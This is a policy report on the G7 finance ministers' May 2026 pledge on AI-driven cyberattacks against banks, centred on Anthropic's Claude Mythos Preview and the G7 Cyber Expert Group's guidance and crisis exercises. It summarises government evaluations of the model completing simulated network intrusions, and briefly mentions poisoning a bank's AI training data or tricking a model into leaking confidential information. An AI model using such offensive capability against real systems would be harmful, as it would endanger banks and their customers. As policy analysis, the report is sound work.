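# The G7 finance ministers' May 2026 pledge on AI cyber risks and what the June 2026 summit adopted

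## Why did an AI model become a matter for finance ministers?

In May 2026 the finance ministers and central bank governors of the Group of Seven (G7) met in Paris and agreed to step up their joint work on cyberattacks that use advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Their concern had started with Claude Mythos, an AI model that the American company Anthropic had announced six weeks earlier. The model is highly capable of finding flaws in software. Satsuki Katayama, Japan's finance minister, told reporters in Paris that the G7 would develop concrete measures before its leaders met in Evian, France, in mid-June, according to the Japanese Financial Services Agency's translated transcript, *Press Conference by KATAYAMA Satsuki* (2026).

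### The G7 and its finance ministers

The G7 consists of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States, with the European Union taking part. It began in the 1970s in response to the oil crisis and unstable currencies. The French Treasury's press kit, *G7 Finance Ministers and Central Bank Governors Meeting* (2026), describes it as an informal group. No treaty gives it powers. The presidency rotates every year, and the country that holds it hosts the meetings and sets the priorities. Agreements between G7 ministers or leaders are political promises, so a bank in Frankfurt or Osaka has no new duty until its own legislature or regulator creates one.

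France took over the G7 presidency on 1 January 2026. Under each presidency, ministers work in separate tracks, such as trade, foreign affairs and digital policy, and each track prepares material for the leaders' annual summit. The finance track, which brings together finance ministers and central bank governors, is the oldest. Roland Lescure, the French finance minister, and François Villeroy de Galhau, governor of the Banque de France, chaired it together in 2026. A big finance meeting usually produces a communiqué, a public text that every member has agreed to, and the leaders then take up the economic decisions their ministers have prepared. In 2026 the ministers had four weeks between their Paris meeting on 18 and 19 May and the leaders' summit in Evian on 15 to 17 June.

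Lescure opened the year with three priorities: the gaps between countries with large external surpluses and countries with large deficits, the supply of critical minerals, and partnerships with developing countries. AI was not among them, though France planned to continue the G7's earlier work on cybersecurity in finance. By May, however, the French Treasury was calling cyber risk the "number one operational risk" for the financial sector. It had also made the dangers of frontier AI models (the most capable general models at a given time) one of its three main concerns for financial stability, alongside cyber crisis management and extreme weather.

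### Claude Mythos

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 in *Project Glasswing* (2026). It is a general-purpose model that was not trained specifically to break into computers. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's own technical account, attributes its hacking ability to general improvements in writing code and reasoning. The company said it did not plan to release the model to the public. It gave access to eleven launch partners, most of them technology firms such as Apple, Google and Microsoft, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. One launch partner, JPMorganChase, was a bank. Anthropic wanted defenders to find and repair vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker can use) before others had an equally capable model.

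Anthropic reported that it had used Mythos to find thousands of severe vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Carlini and colleagues reported that over 99% of the flaws were still unrepaired on the day of the announcement, which matters more to a bank supervisor than how many were found. By late May, Anthropic wrote in its update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) that progress was limited by checking, reporting and repairing flaws, and no longer by finding them.

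All of this came from the company selling the model. The first outside test came from the British government's AI Security Institute, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. The institute also had it attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which the institute estimated would take a person about 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in three of ten attempts. But the simulated company had no staff defending it, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms, so the institute could not tell whether Mythos would get through the defences of a well-protected organisation, as a large bank ought to be.

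In May the institute tested a newer version, which completed the same attack in six of ten attempts and finished a second simulation that the first version had failed to complete, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

Some observers questioned the alarm. The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a fantastic public relations move, denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic was withholding the details needed to check. Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, in *Financial Stability Implications of Technological Disruption in Cyber Security* (2026), also suspected an element of commercial positioning. The British results suggest that Mythos was better than other models at carrying out attacks, but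 they do not settle which model finds the most flaws. In the first round, Mythos completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, against 16 for the next best model, an older one from Anthropic. The ranking may not matter much to a finance minister. As the Banco de España pointed out, even if Mythos were no better than its rivals, it would be one more step in the improvement of tools that criminals will eventually obtain, and several such models would spread faster than one.

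### How an attack could spread through the financial system

Hospitals and car makers run flawed software too, but banks differ mostly in how an outage at one bank affects the others.

Many banks still depend on old systems, whose code can hold flaws that nobody has noticed for decades. Digital Watch, in *Financial institutions increase cyber defences following AI security findings*, described banks in the United States, Europe and Japan rechecking such systems in the spring of 2026, with smaller banks relying on what larger ones told them. An attacker needs only one usable flaw, while a bank has to test each repair and install it without interrupting its customers' payments. If a model finds hundreds of flaws at once, the bank cannot fix them all in a week. Financial institutions would have to decide what to fix first, as Katayama told Jiji Press in *Japan's Katayama Says G7 to Discuss AI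 Defense Standards* (2026). The IMF, in *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* (2026), noted that closed software written for the financial industry is harder to attack than open-source code, which anyone can read, but it expected this protection to weaken quickly.

Banks also buy operating systems, cloud computing and payment software from many of the same companies, so a flaw in one product can leave hundreds of banks vulnerable at the same time. In the IMF note *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues (2026) regard this as the main danger to financial stability. They worry less about new kinds of attack than about familiar kinds that reach many institutions through shared technology.

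Payments then carry the trouble to banks that no attacker has touched. There is a real case. Kotidis and Schreft (2025), in *The Propagation of Cyberattacks through the Financial System*, studied an attack that forced a technology supplier to American banks offline for several days. In an earlier version, *Cyberattacks and Financial Stability* (2022), they traced the effects in order:

1. Banks that used the supplier had difficulty sending payments over Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for payments between banks, even though the Federal Reserve gave them extra time.
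2. Other banks therefore received less money than they were expecting.
3. Those banks risked having too little in their own accounts at the central bank to make the payments they owed, which would have passed the shortage on again.

The third step, which could have turned a nuisance into a crisis, largely did not happen. The banks in the middle borrowed or drew on their reserves, and being able to send payments after hours helped stop the shortage from spreading. Emergency plans at the banks and the supplier cut the initial damage by more than half. The case therefore supports the worry about contagion, but it also shows that preparation works, at least against an attack on one supplier.

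A much larger failure has so far only been modeled. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York calculated that an attack disabling any one of the five most active American banks in the payment network would affect 38% of the network on average, according to MBA Newslink's *New York Fed Warns of Financial System 'Pre-Mortem' Cyber Risk*. Both pieces of research concern payments inside the United States and do not measure the effect on banks abroad. But payments also cross borders, and the New York Fed is a hub for financial transactions around the world. On the international risk, the Banco de España concluded that if large parts of the network leave their flaws unrepaired, attacks on them could spread to the rest.

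The last concern is confidence. A bank lends out much of the money that its customers deposit, so it cannot repay everyone at once. The Banco de España cites research linking cyberattacks to withdrawals, and notes that customers may move to a bank that looks safer even when it is not. It also says a general crisis would require a severe, prolonged attack on several banks at once, or on a supplier that many of them use. A single incident is unlikely to cause one. Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee (2025), the economists behind the New York model, add that cyberattacks differ from storms or power cuts because somebody chooses the target and the moment. A hostile state could wait for a week when markets were already under strain.

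The Banco de España found no evidence of an immediate threat to the whole system and warned against alarmist readings. That seems right for the spring of 2026. Research supports the individual links in the chain, but an AI-assisted attack strong enough to run through all of them was still hypothetical. Finance ministers and central banks had to take the possibility seriously because they would have to keep payments running and the banking system stable if such an attack happened.

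### April 2026: the alarm reaches the G7

The American authorities acted first. On 7 April, the day of Anthropic's announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell called the heads of Wall Street banks to the Treasury to warn them about Mythos and models like it. *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) relied on unnamed sources, but White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett then confirmed the meeting on television, according to *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (Claims Journal, 2026).

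A week later, the world's finance officials were in Washington for the spring meetings of the IMF and the World Bank. Accounts differ on how prominent Mythos was there. *Latest AI models could threaten world banking system, financial officials warn* (2026), a Financial Times report carried by The Irish Times, said the model dominated the discussions. *Mythos AI sparks fear and confusion among global finance elite* (2026), a Bloomberg report in The Star, put the war in the Middle East first and described Mythos as an added dread. The officials quoted in both were worried. Christine Lagarde, president of the European Central Bank, said that "if it falls in the wrong hands, it could be really bad", and she saw no existing framework for governing such things. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, called it a very serious challenge.

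Part of the worry was that some European regulators were being asked to judge the danger of Mythos, a foreign company's model, when they said they had not been able to try it. Executives at a big bank and a large financial infrastructure group in Europe told the Financial Times that they had not been able to try it either, while several large American banks were already working with it.

The G7 ministers probably discussed the model when they met in Washington on 15 April, but the evidence is thin. The meeting produced no joint statement. The French Finance Ministry's summary (2026) covered the Middle East, critical minerals and Ukraine and did not mention AI. Burns and Strupczewski (2026), in *G7 finance chiefs say it is urgent to limit Middle East war's...*, reported the same three subjects for Reuters, and so did Ikeda, Yasuda and colleagues (2026) in their account of the week for Japan's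 finance ministry. Katayama's remarks to the press afterwards, reported in Jiji Press' *G-7 Finance Chiefs Seek to De-Escalate Middle East Tensions* (2026), were about oil, Asian economies and monetary policy.

But two unnamed people familiar with the talks told Bloomberg that the ministers had discussed the need for an international framework to oversee AI, because no country could deal with the risks of Mythos alone. One of them said there was support for exploring the idea but no clear way forward. Canada's finance minister, François-Philippe Champagne, said on the record that same day that he wanted to raise Mythos with his counterparts. The two accounts are compatible, because a short summary of the main subjects could easily leave out a conversation that ended without a decision. The ministers cannot have made a public commitment in April, since they published no agreed text.

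The G7 was also a plausible forum for the subject. Threats to financial stability normally go to the Financial Stability Board, a wider body of financial authorities that Bailey also chairs. According to the Bloomberg report, the board has mostly stayed in the background on cyber risk because some members are unwilling to disclose their weaknesses to a group that includes China. That leaves much of the work to smaller groups, and the G7 already had a Cyber Expert Group advising its finance ministers. Still, by 20 April the board was collecting information on Mythos from its members, as Noonan and Hertzberg (2026) reported in *Global Financial Watchdog to Share Insights on Anthropic's Mythos*.

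Katayama had already taken up the subject in Tokyo. At a press conference on 22 April, she said that concerns about the stability of banks were the responsibility of finance ministers (Mondo Visione, *Mythos*, 2026). She added that the head of the Eurogroup, the forum of euro-area finance ministers, had expressed strong concern to her in a recent meeting. Two days later she announced a joint working group with the financial industry (Jiji Press, *Japan to Set up Panel to Address Risks from Claude Mythos*, 2026). AI-assisted attacks on banks were on the agenda when the G7 ministers met in Paris the following month (Jiji Press, *G7 Finance Chiefs Kick Off 2-Day Meeting in Paris*, 2026).

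### Timeline, April to October 2026

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview; Bessent and Powell meet bank chiefs |
| 15 April | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors meet in Washington |
| 24 April | Japan announces a working group on Mythos with its financial industry |
| 7 May | The IMF publishes its warning on AI and cyberattacks |
| May | G7 financial authorities hold a cross-border coordination exercise |
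| 18–19 May | G7 finance ministers and central bank governors meet in Paris and issue a communiqué |
| 12 June | US export controls force Anthropic to withdraw Mythos 5, until 1 July |
| 15–17 June | G7 leaders meet at Evian; they issue their statement on growth on 17 June |
| 2 July | Jiji Press reports Katayama's plan for G7 talks on AI defence standards |
| 31 August–1 September | Scheduled G7 finance meeting in the United States |
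| 6 October | Anthropic expands access to its cyber capabilities for security professionals |
| Week of 12 October | Scheduled G7 finance meeting in Bangkok |

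## What did the finance ministers promise in Paris?

The ministers and governors made one written promise in Paris about cyberattacks that use AI. Their advisers in the G7 Cyber Expert Group would map the risks and, "where appropriate", share more information and identify best practices. The promise had no deadline. The June deadline reported in the press came from Satsuki Katayama, who told reporters on the first evening that the G7 had agreed to develop concrete measures in the run-up to Evian.

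### The wording of the communiqué

The main communiqué that the G7 (2026) issued on 19 May has 31 numbered paragraphs. The promise about AI and cyberattacks is the last sentence of paragraph 21.

The ministers began that paragraph by committing "to take actions to further strengthen our shared response capabilities" and to prepare the financial sector better. Their only example was a cross-border exercise that was already over. They said the Cyber Expert Group would work on managing cyber incidents and assess threats more broadly. It was also studying, with a second group, the risks from quantum computers, which may one day break the encryption that banks rely on. Finally, the Cyber Expert Group was "undertaking additional efforts" on AI. It would map the dangers and benefits that AI brings to cybersecurity and, where appropriate, "enhance information sharing and identify best practices".

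The ministers promised little in that last sentence. The group had apparently begun the work already, so they were mostly reporting on it rather than ordering it. They did not promise to publish the map. Banks and supervisors can ignore the best practices, which are only advice. And "where appropriate" lets a member hold back information about its own banks without breaking the pledge. The phrase is common in diplomatic texts, and the ministers used it elsewhere in this one, for example about sharing data on non-bank finance. But here it makes sharing information optional, and a bank would gain most from hearing quickly about a flaw that somebody abroad had found.

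They did not name Mythos or Anthropic. The closest they came was a reference to "the recent developments regarding frontier AI models".

Paragraph 24 is about AI in finance generally and barely mentions security. The ministers welcomed a discussion among officials, supervisors and financial firms about the opportunities and risks of AI. They also appreciated efforts to monitor how AI is spreading through businesses and how firms expect it to affect productivity and jobs. The results of business surveys "may be incorporated" into a G7 dashboard on AI, which the G7 plans to update in November, five months after the summit. That is the only date the communiqué gives for any work on AI.

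| What the ministers wrote | Who acts | What they produce | By when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strengthen shared response and preparedness (21) | Ministers and governors | Unspecified "actions" | No date |
| Address the management of cyber incidents and assess threats (21) | Cyber Expert Group | Threat assessments, with no promise to publish | No date |
| Map cyber risks and opportunities related to AI (21) | Cyber Expert Group | A map, with no promise to publish | No date; under way |
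| Share more information and identify best practices, "where appropriate" (21) | Cyber Expert Group | Best practices | No date |
| Discuss opportunities and risks of AI in finance (24) | Officials, supervisors and financial firms | Nothing specified | Ongoing |
| Monitor how AI spreads through businesses (24) | Central banks and finance ministries | Survey results, possibly for the dashboard | Dashboard update in November |

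The ministers' communiqué gave no date for the work on AI and cyberattacks, although the Evian summit, four weeks away, was an obvious one. The G7 does include dates in its communiqués when it has them. In this one, the ministers promised an event on financing critical minerals on 10 June and a workshop on private credit (lending by investment funds and other non-banks) in the second half of 2026. They also expected the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich economies, to report by the end of the year on taxing the digital economy, and they welcomed a finished report on how financial firms should prepare for quantum computing. Still, the ministers had published nothing on AI and cyberattacks in April, and the Cyber Expert Group now had public backing from every member to work on frontier AI.

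The ministers issued a second communiqué on the same day, after consulting their counterparts from Brazil, India, Kenya and South Korea. Its nine paragraphs cover the world economy and trade imbalances and do not mention AI or cyber risk (G7, 2026). The central banks commit to "the continued resilience of the financial system", but in a paragraph on inflation and interest rates. Therefore, only the G7 members made the pledge on AI.

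### Where the June deadline came from

On 19 May, Jiji Press' *G7 Finance Chiefs Worried over Impacts of Middle East Crisis* (2026) reported, without giving a source, that the G7 "will come up with specific countermeasures against such cyberattacks" in the run-up to the summit. It also quoted the communiqué on sharing information and identifying best practices, but left out the words "where appropriate" immediately before the quotation, which made the promise look firmer than it was.

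Jiji had reported the day before, in *G7 Expresses Concern over Rising Interest Rates* (Jiji Press, 2026), that the officials agreed to share information and draw up concrete measures. According to that report, Katayama said she had told the meeting that the G7 should reach a decision by the June summit. Nation Thailand carried the same remark in almost the same words, so it adds little independent confirmation.

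Katayama had spoken to reporters in Paris at 7:12 that evening. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript, she had proposed to her colleagues that the G7 respond to any attack together, and she wanted this settled "by the time of the G7 Leaders' Summit". She said everyone had agreed that G7 experts would monitor cyber risks closely, that members would promptly share ways of dealing with them, and that the G7 would "develop further concrete measures toward the Summit in Evian". She said this work would cover frontier models, including Mythos and versions of OpenAI's and Google's models.

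The second statement is almost certainly the source of Jiji's "specific countermeasures," and it is looser than the first. Working "toward" a summit can mean finishing by then or only making progress by then. The transcript is a provisional translation from Japanese, so one preposition is weak evidence, but Katayama's other answers also suggest that she had not secured a firm deadline. She expected the discussions to become "considerably more concrete" by Evian, and she said it would be interesting to see how much could go into the leaders' declaration.

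The next evening, Katayama gave a joint press conference with Kazuo Ueda, the governor of the Bank of Japan. The Financial Services Agency (FSA) published an excerpt, *Summary of the Joint Press Conference by Minister Katayama* (Japan's FSA, 2026), which contains no remarks by Ueda. Katayama now described the agreement much as the communiqué does, saying that G7 experts would exchange more information and work on identifying best practices. She still named Mythos but no longer gave a deadline. She also said that meetings of finance ministers and central bank governors play a central role in shaping what the leaders adopt.

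Nobody else who attended the meeting appears to have publicly confirmed the deadline. Roland Lescure, who chaired the meeting, spoke to reporters afterwards about trade imbalances and critical minerals, and Scott Bessent gave Reuters an interview about Chinese exports. Lescure's co-chair, François Villeroy de Galhau, discussed Mythos two days later when he presented the annual report of the French banking and insurance supervisor. In that speech, *Broadening the horizon* (Villeroy de Galhau, 2026), he called cyber risk a genuine systemic risk and described a "quantum leap" in the performance of models such as Mythos. He said authorities would have to act ever more quickly and show "responsiveness and responsibility", but he did not mention the G7's plans or a date in June.

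The deadline therefore rests on one minister's account of a closed meeting, and that account went further than the members' joint text. Katayama did not necessarily invent it. Officials usually negotiate most of a communiqué before their ministers arrive, so the ministers may have agreed on Monday to something that was too late or too vague to include. They may also have responded favorably to a Japanese proposal that she then reported as a decision. The public record doesn't show which happened, but no G7 text set a June deadline for countermeasures, and Japan's finance minister led the public to expect some by then.

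### What Katayama wanted decided

Before the Paris meeting, Katayama met Bessent in Tokyo on 11 and 12 May, over a two-hour dinner and then in a 35-minute meeting. According to the Financial Services Agency's transcript of her 12 May press conference, she told him that allies should respond together to AI-related cyber threats, and he agreed. They planned to continue the discussion at the G7 meeting. She also learned that the US Treasury had made considerable progress over the previous two weeks on protocols with the AI companies. She thought China could catch up within six months or a year, and said Western partners had to keep such technology from becoming a weapon in the wrong hands.

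In Paris she asked for flaws to be repaired promptly, for like-minded countries to have access to frontier models so that they could find their own weaknesses, and for the G7 to respond to attacks as a group. The last request is recognisable in the communiqué's phrase "shared response capabilities", but the ministers wrote nothing about the other two.

Access was the most delicate of the three, because the companies were American and the other governments depended on Washington's goodwill. A reporter asked Katayama how the G7 could act together when some countries could use Mythos and others could not. She replied that the United States had given a very detailed explanation that day and that no country had taken a particularly negative view of access. She said Japan hoped to get access through arrangements such as Anthropic's Project Glasswing, and many of the others seemed to expect to do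 the same. But she called access a very significant issue on which much work remained.

She would not give details of the discussion, which took place under the Chatham House Rule. The rule lets participants use what they hear but not reveal who said it. She did say that some participants had mentioned the Five Eyes as a possible framework alongside the G7. The Five Eyes is an intelligence alliance of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Four G7 countries, including Japan, are not members, so they would have had good reason to prefer the G7.

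One of Katayama's remarks suggests that the ministers still had only a rough grasp of the technology. She said the American firms had identified an ability to detect vulnerabilities "with a probability exceeding 70 percent". This looks like a garbled version of the British AI Security Institute's finding that Mythos succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level security puzzles. That test did not measure how often the model finds a flaw in a real system, such as a bank's.

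Katayama said the cyber experts and the ministers' deputies, the senior officials who prepare these meetings, would "work intensively" over the coming month to produce the concrete measures. The communiqué mentions only the experts. The difference matters because deputies negotiate for their ministers and can settle political questions such as access, while cybersecurity specialists can mostly offer advice.

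### What France wanted

France had put the subject on the agenda, but it had asked for less than Katayama did. The French Treasury wrote in its press kit that it wanted the members to improve their shared understanding of cyber threats and to have a framework for coordinating their response when an incident hits the financial sector. It also planned to study how AI affects cybersecurity, particularly since the newest models could identify many vulnerabilities, and wrote that the spread of AI made cooperation on "suitable regulatory responses" more necessary.

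Much of this appeared in the communiqué in a milder form. The shared understanding became the Cyber Expert Group's map of risks, and the framework for a coordinated response was reduced to a line about the group addressing the management of cyber incidents. The communiqué left out regulation of AI.

The French Treasury described the whole meeting as preparation for economic decisions that the leaders would take up at Evian, and Lescure wrote in his foreword that the ministers had to carry their momentum through to the summit. The Treasury had set no June deadline for AI in particular. Katayama's timetable for AI used the date that France had in mind for the finance track as a whole.

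Cyber risk ranked lower in *France's G7 Presidency* (2026), the French finance ministry's opening-day press release, which most journalists would have read first. The major priorities were still the three that Lescure had set out at the start of the year. The ministry expected months of work on the finance track to produce "deliverables", meaning agreed results that the leaders could build on. It mentioned cybersecurity further down, with Ukraine and the Middle East, among current affairs on which the members would exchange views.

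The programme in the press kit listed one 90-minute session on Monday afternoon to cover financial stability, new technologies and extreme weather. The ministers seem to have spent more time on AI than planned. Katayama said they had discussed it in depth over a closed lunch, and the only lunch on Monday's programme was supposed to be about global imbalances.

### What else was on the table

The ministers met during the war that followed the US and Israeli attack on Iran. Iran had all but closed the Strait of Hormuz, which carries much of the Gulf's oil and gas. Energy prices had risen, fertiliser was running short, and investors were selling government bonds because they feared inflation. On the first day of the meeting, President Trump announced that he had paused a planned attack on Iran. The Reuters article *G7 finance ministers urge action on economic imbalances, some point to China*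 (Martinez, Lawder and Thomas, 2026) described other G7 members as frustrated that Washington had gone to war without considering how closing the strait would affect the economy.

The first seven paragraphs of the main communiqué were about Ukraine. The members agreed to support Ukraine and to help find at least 500 million euros for urgent repairs to the Chornobyl reactor's shelter, which a Russian drone had struck. They were less united on Russian oil. The United States had just extended for another 30 days a waiver that let energy-poor countries buy it. Lescure said it was up to Bessent to justify the extension. Valdis Dombrovskis, the European economy commissioner, said this was "unfortunately" one of the topics on which the G7 was not fully aligned.

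France's main subject was trade imbalances, for which Bessent and Katayama blamed China. Lescure blamed Chinese overproduction, American overconsumption and European underinvestment. On critical minerals, Bessent said the G7 was working on reserves and minimum prices, so that China could not undercut new suppliers.

Martinez and colleagues called the discussions of the war's economic effects and the bond markets "light on concrete measures". Their long account of the two days does not mention AI or cyberattacks. The ministers were therefore vague on other subjects as well as AI, although they made specific, dated promises on minerals and private credit, where officials had done the preparation.

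There is little sign that disagreement over AI weakened the text. Before the meeting, Lescure had warned that the members did not agree on everything, "first and foremost with our American friends", as *Financial stability, support for Ukraine, artificial intelligence and critical minerals* (Agence Europe) quoted him. Afterwards he called the talks "frank, sometimes difficult", The Standard reported. He did not connect either remark to AI, and the disputes that reporters described were about Iran and Russian oil. A simpler explanation is that Anthropic had announced Mythos six weeks before the meeting, and officials had spent much of that time on the economic damage from a war.

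## What could the G7's own expert groups do before the summit?

Katayama wanted concrete measures from the G7's cyber experts within a month. The G7 had two groups of them, one from financial authorities and one from national cybersecurity agencies. They could write advice, share information and rehearse a crisis, but they could not order a bank to fix a flaw or give a government access to Mythos. By May 2026 the financial experts had already published a statement on AI and two guides to handling a cyberattack, and they finished a simulated attack on the day the ministers began meeting in Paris.

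### The G7 Cyber Expert Group

The G7 Cyber Expert Group, which the ministers named in their communiqué, has existed since 2015. Its members come from the financial authorities of the G7 countries and the European Union, and it advises finance ministers and central bank governors. The US Treasury and the Bank of England co-chair it. According to the U.S. Treasury's *G7 Cyber Expert Group Publishes Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response*, the group coordinates cybersecurity policy and serves as a platform for sharing information and responding to incidents. So when the ministers promised in Paris to "enhance" information sharing, they were asking for more of what the group was already supposed to do.

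The group is best known for its "Fundamental Elements", a series of short papers on subjects such as ransomware and risks from outside suppliers. Its papers on AI, quantum computing and incident response are not binding. The experts usually say so in the text, for example by writing that a statement "does not set guidance or regulatory expectations". A central bank or supervisor can still include the group's ideas in its own requirements.

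The group can set target dates when it has had time to prepare. In January 2026 the G7 Cyber Expert Group (2026) published a roadmap suggesting that financial firms move their most critical systems to quantum-safe encryption in 2030–32 and finish the transition by 2035. The roadmap came 16 months after the group's first warning about quantum computers, in September 2024, and in that time a task force consulted industry and standards bodies. The weeks between Paris and Evian were enough time for a short statement about frontier AI, but probably not for detailed guidance that banks had reviewed.

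### What the experts had written about AI

The G7 Cyber Expert Group (2025) had already issued a five-page statement of this kind on AI and cybersecurity in September 2025, seven months before Anthropic announced Mythos. The group called AI "the latest in a continuum of significant innovations" and sorted its effects by who would benefit or suffer.

Defenders could use AI to notice unusual network activity, catch fraud, and find software flaws and decide which to repair first. Attackers could use it to write convincing personal emails, imitate voices and faces, build malicious software that changes to avoid detection, and search more quickly for weak points in networks and software libraries. They could also target a bank's own AI systems by tampering with the data a model learns from or tricking the model into revealing confidential information. Bank staff could accidentally leak secrets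 by typing them into a public chatbot.

The experts also worried that if many banks rely on the same AI provider, an incident there could disrupt all of them. The damage would depend on how easily the banks could replace the service. The experts expected institutions without AI expertise to be more vulnerable.

They then put seven questions to banks. Most are about ordinary good management, such as whether a bank checks where its data comes from, records unusual events and has a way to find enough staff who understand AI. The most relevant to Mythos is whether a bank has updated its incident plans for attacks that use AI. The experts suggested that authorities learn more about the technology, encourage senior managers to take an interest, keep in touch with technology firms and include AI in their existing work on risk.

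The experts listed AI's ability to find flaws in software among the benefits for defenders. They expected attackers to gain faster reconnaissance, which "could lead to increased effectiveness of attacks". They did not foresee that one model would find flaws faster than people could repair them. None of the seven questions is about how quickly a bank could install hundreds of repairs. The statement also does not cover what supervisors should do when a company withholds its best model.

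The group can hardly be blamed for this. In September 2025 the abilities that made Mythos alarming had not yet been demonstrated, and a bank that had honestly answered the question about incident plans would have been better prepared in April. But the statement's tone soon seemed out of date. Martin (2026) reported in *Cyber risk from frontier AI poses ‘most immediate concern’* that by late August 2026 Andrew Bailey, whose Bank of England co-chairs the group, was calling cyber risk from frontier AI the "most immediate concern" for the global financial system. The group's list of recent publications at the end of July still included only one on AI, the September 2025 statement.

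### Two guides for the aftermath of an attack

The group's guidance on incidents remains more useful, because a central bank has to contact its counterparts abroad whether a person or an AI model found the vulnerability.

The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 Fundamental Elements of Collective Cyber Incident Response and Recovery* (2025) contains ten principles for an arrangement in which authorities, banks and their important suppliers respond to an attack together. The members would decide beforehand who belongs, who leads, and how serious an incident has to be before they activate the arrangement. In a crisis they would share technical information, anonymously if necessary, and coordinate what they tell the public, perhaps by warning each other before anyone publishes a statement. They could prepare drastic measures in advance, including a bank holiday, and they would need a backup way to communicate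 in case the attack or a power cut disabled the usual one. Afterwards they would review what went wrong.

The experts acknowledged that a larger group is less likely to leave out somebody important, but it decides more slowly and is worse at keeping secrets.

The paper is a template, so each country or industry still has to build its own arrangement. It also has the same weakness as the Paris communiqué, because the experts described better information sharing as one of the main advantages, but only "as appropriate and consistent with legal requirements".

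The other guide deals with a narrower problem. When attackers break into a bank or a technology supplier, its partners usually cut their connections to protect themselves, and later they have to decide when it is safe to connect again. If they reconnect too early, they may let the attackers in. If they wait too long, they prolong the disruption to payments. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *Reconnection Framework Best Practice*, from July 2025, divides the process into five phases:

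1. **Assess.** The victim works out how the attackers got in and what they damaged.
2. **Remediate.** It restores its systems to a state it can trust, and gathers evidence that it has done so.
3. **Assure.** It gives its partners that evidence, typically in a statement signed by the executive responsible for security. An independent security firm may have to back it up.
4. **Reconnect.** A few selected partners connect first and run test transactions. Others follow, and everyone watches the systems more closely than usual.
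5. **Recover.** Normal service resumes.

The phases can overlap, since a partner may ask for more evidence after the first tests. British and American industry bodies had already developed similar procedures. The G7 version gives banks in different countries a common set of terms and steps, so a supplier with customers in London and New York does not have to follow two conflicting procedures during a crisis.

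An attack through software that hundreds of banks share would make this harder. Many victims would need outside investigators at the same time, and a bank could not safely reconnect to anyone until the software's maker had fixed it. The G7 Cyber Expert Group added detail in its *Reconnection Framework Best Practice Technical Annex* (2026), but published it on 31 July, six weeks after the summit.

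### The exercises of 2024 and 2026

Guidance is of little use to officials who have never practised using it. On 17 April 2024 the G7 Cyber Expert Group held a cross-border coordination exercise, in which financial authorities simulated a joint response to a large cyberattack. According to the UK government's *G7 Cyber Expert Group conducts cross-border coordination exercise in the financial sector* (2024), 23 authorities took part along with private companies. The UK participants came from the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, as UKAuthority's *Treasury and FCA staff complete G7 cyber exercise* reported. Italy sent its finance ministry, central bank and market regulator, CONSOB.

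The organisers imagined a large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure, the shared systems that process payments and trades, in every G7 jurisdiction at once. They wanted the authorities to communicate and coordinate their actions better. Nothing in the announcement suggests that anyone tested a bank's technical defences.

The next exercise ended on 18 May 2026. The G7 Cyber Expert Group's *G7 2026 Cross Border Coordination Exercise (CBCE) Press Release* (2026) again describes a large attack across all G7 jurisdictions and the same types of authority. This time the organisers tested improvements to incident response, recovery and crisis communication that officials had identified in earlier simulations and workshops. They did not publish what the improvements were or how well they worked.

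| | 2024 exercise | 2026 exercise |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 17 April | Concluded 18 May |
| Simulated attack | Large attack on financial firms and market infrastructure in all G7 jurisdictions | Large attack across all G7 jurisdictions |
| Authorities | 23, from finance ministries, central banks, bank supervisors and market regulators | The same four types; no number published |
| Private companies | Took part | Not mentioned |
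| Main purpose | Practise communication and coordination | Test improvements identified in earlier simulations and workshops |
| AI in the scenario | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Announced | Within a week | 31 July, more than ten weeks later |

The press release is short and may simply have left out the private companies. If they did not take part, the 2026 exercise was less realistic in one respect, since a bank or its supplier would normally be the first to notice an attack and would have to decide whom to tell.

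It is odder that the authorities waited until the end of July to publish their accounts of the exercise, which the ministers had mentioned in their communiqué on 19 May. In the Banque de France's account, *Le groupe d’experts cybersécurité du G7 conduit avec succès son exercice* (2026), Ivan Odonnat, who is responsible for financial stability at the bank, said the exercise had shown that the authorities could share critical information rapidly. That may be true, but the claim comes from a participant, and nobody outside can check the results.

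The group also announced in July that it had adopted a new long-term strategy to hold such exercises more often and more consistently. The last two were two years apart, so this would be a real change, but the group has not published the strategy or a calendar. The G7 Cyber Expert Group had given similar advice to authorities and financial firms in its *G-7 Fundamental Elements of Cyber Exercise Programmes* (2020), which advised them to rehearse their plans regularly. Francis Brooke of the US Treasury linked the work to the American presidency of the G7 in 2027, saying that the Treasury looked forward to "deepening practical cooperation" through the group.

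No published source shows that the 2026 exercise involved AI. The American and French announcements and the Bank of Canada's (2026) version mention AI only in the title of the 2025 statement, which they list among other publications at the end. They do not explain how the imaginary attackers got in, so an AI model could have played some part. But the exercise ended less than six weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, and the organisers had probably written most of the scenario before that announcement. Colliander (2026) reported in *AI-attacker mot banker ökar* that the G7 ministers agreed in October to hold exercises specifically on AI-driven attacks, which they would have needed less if they had just held one.

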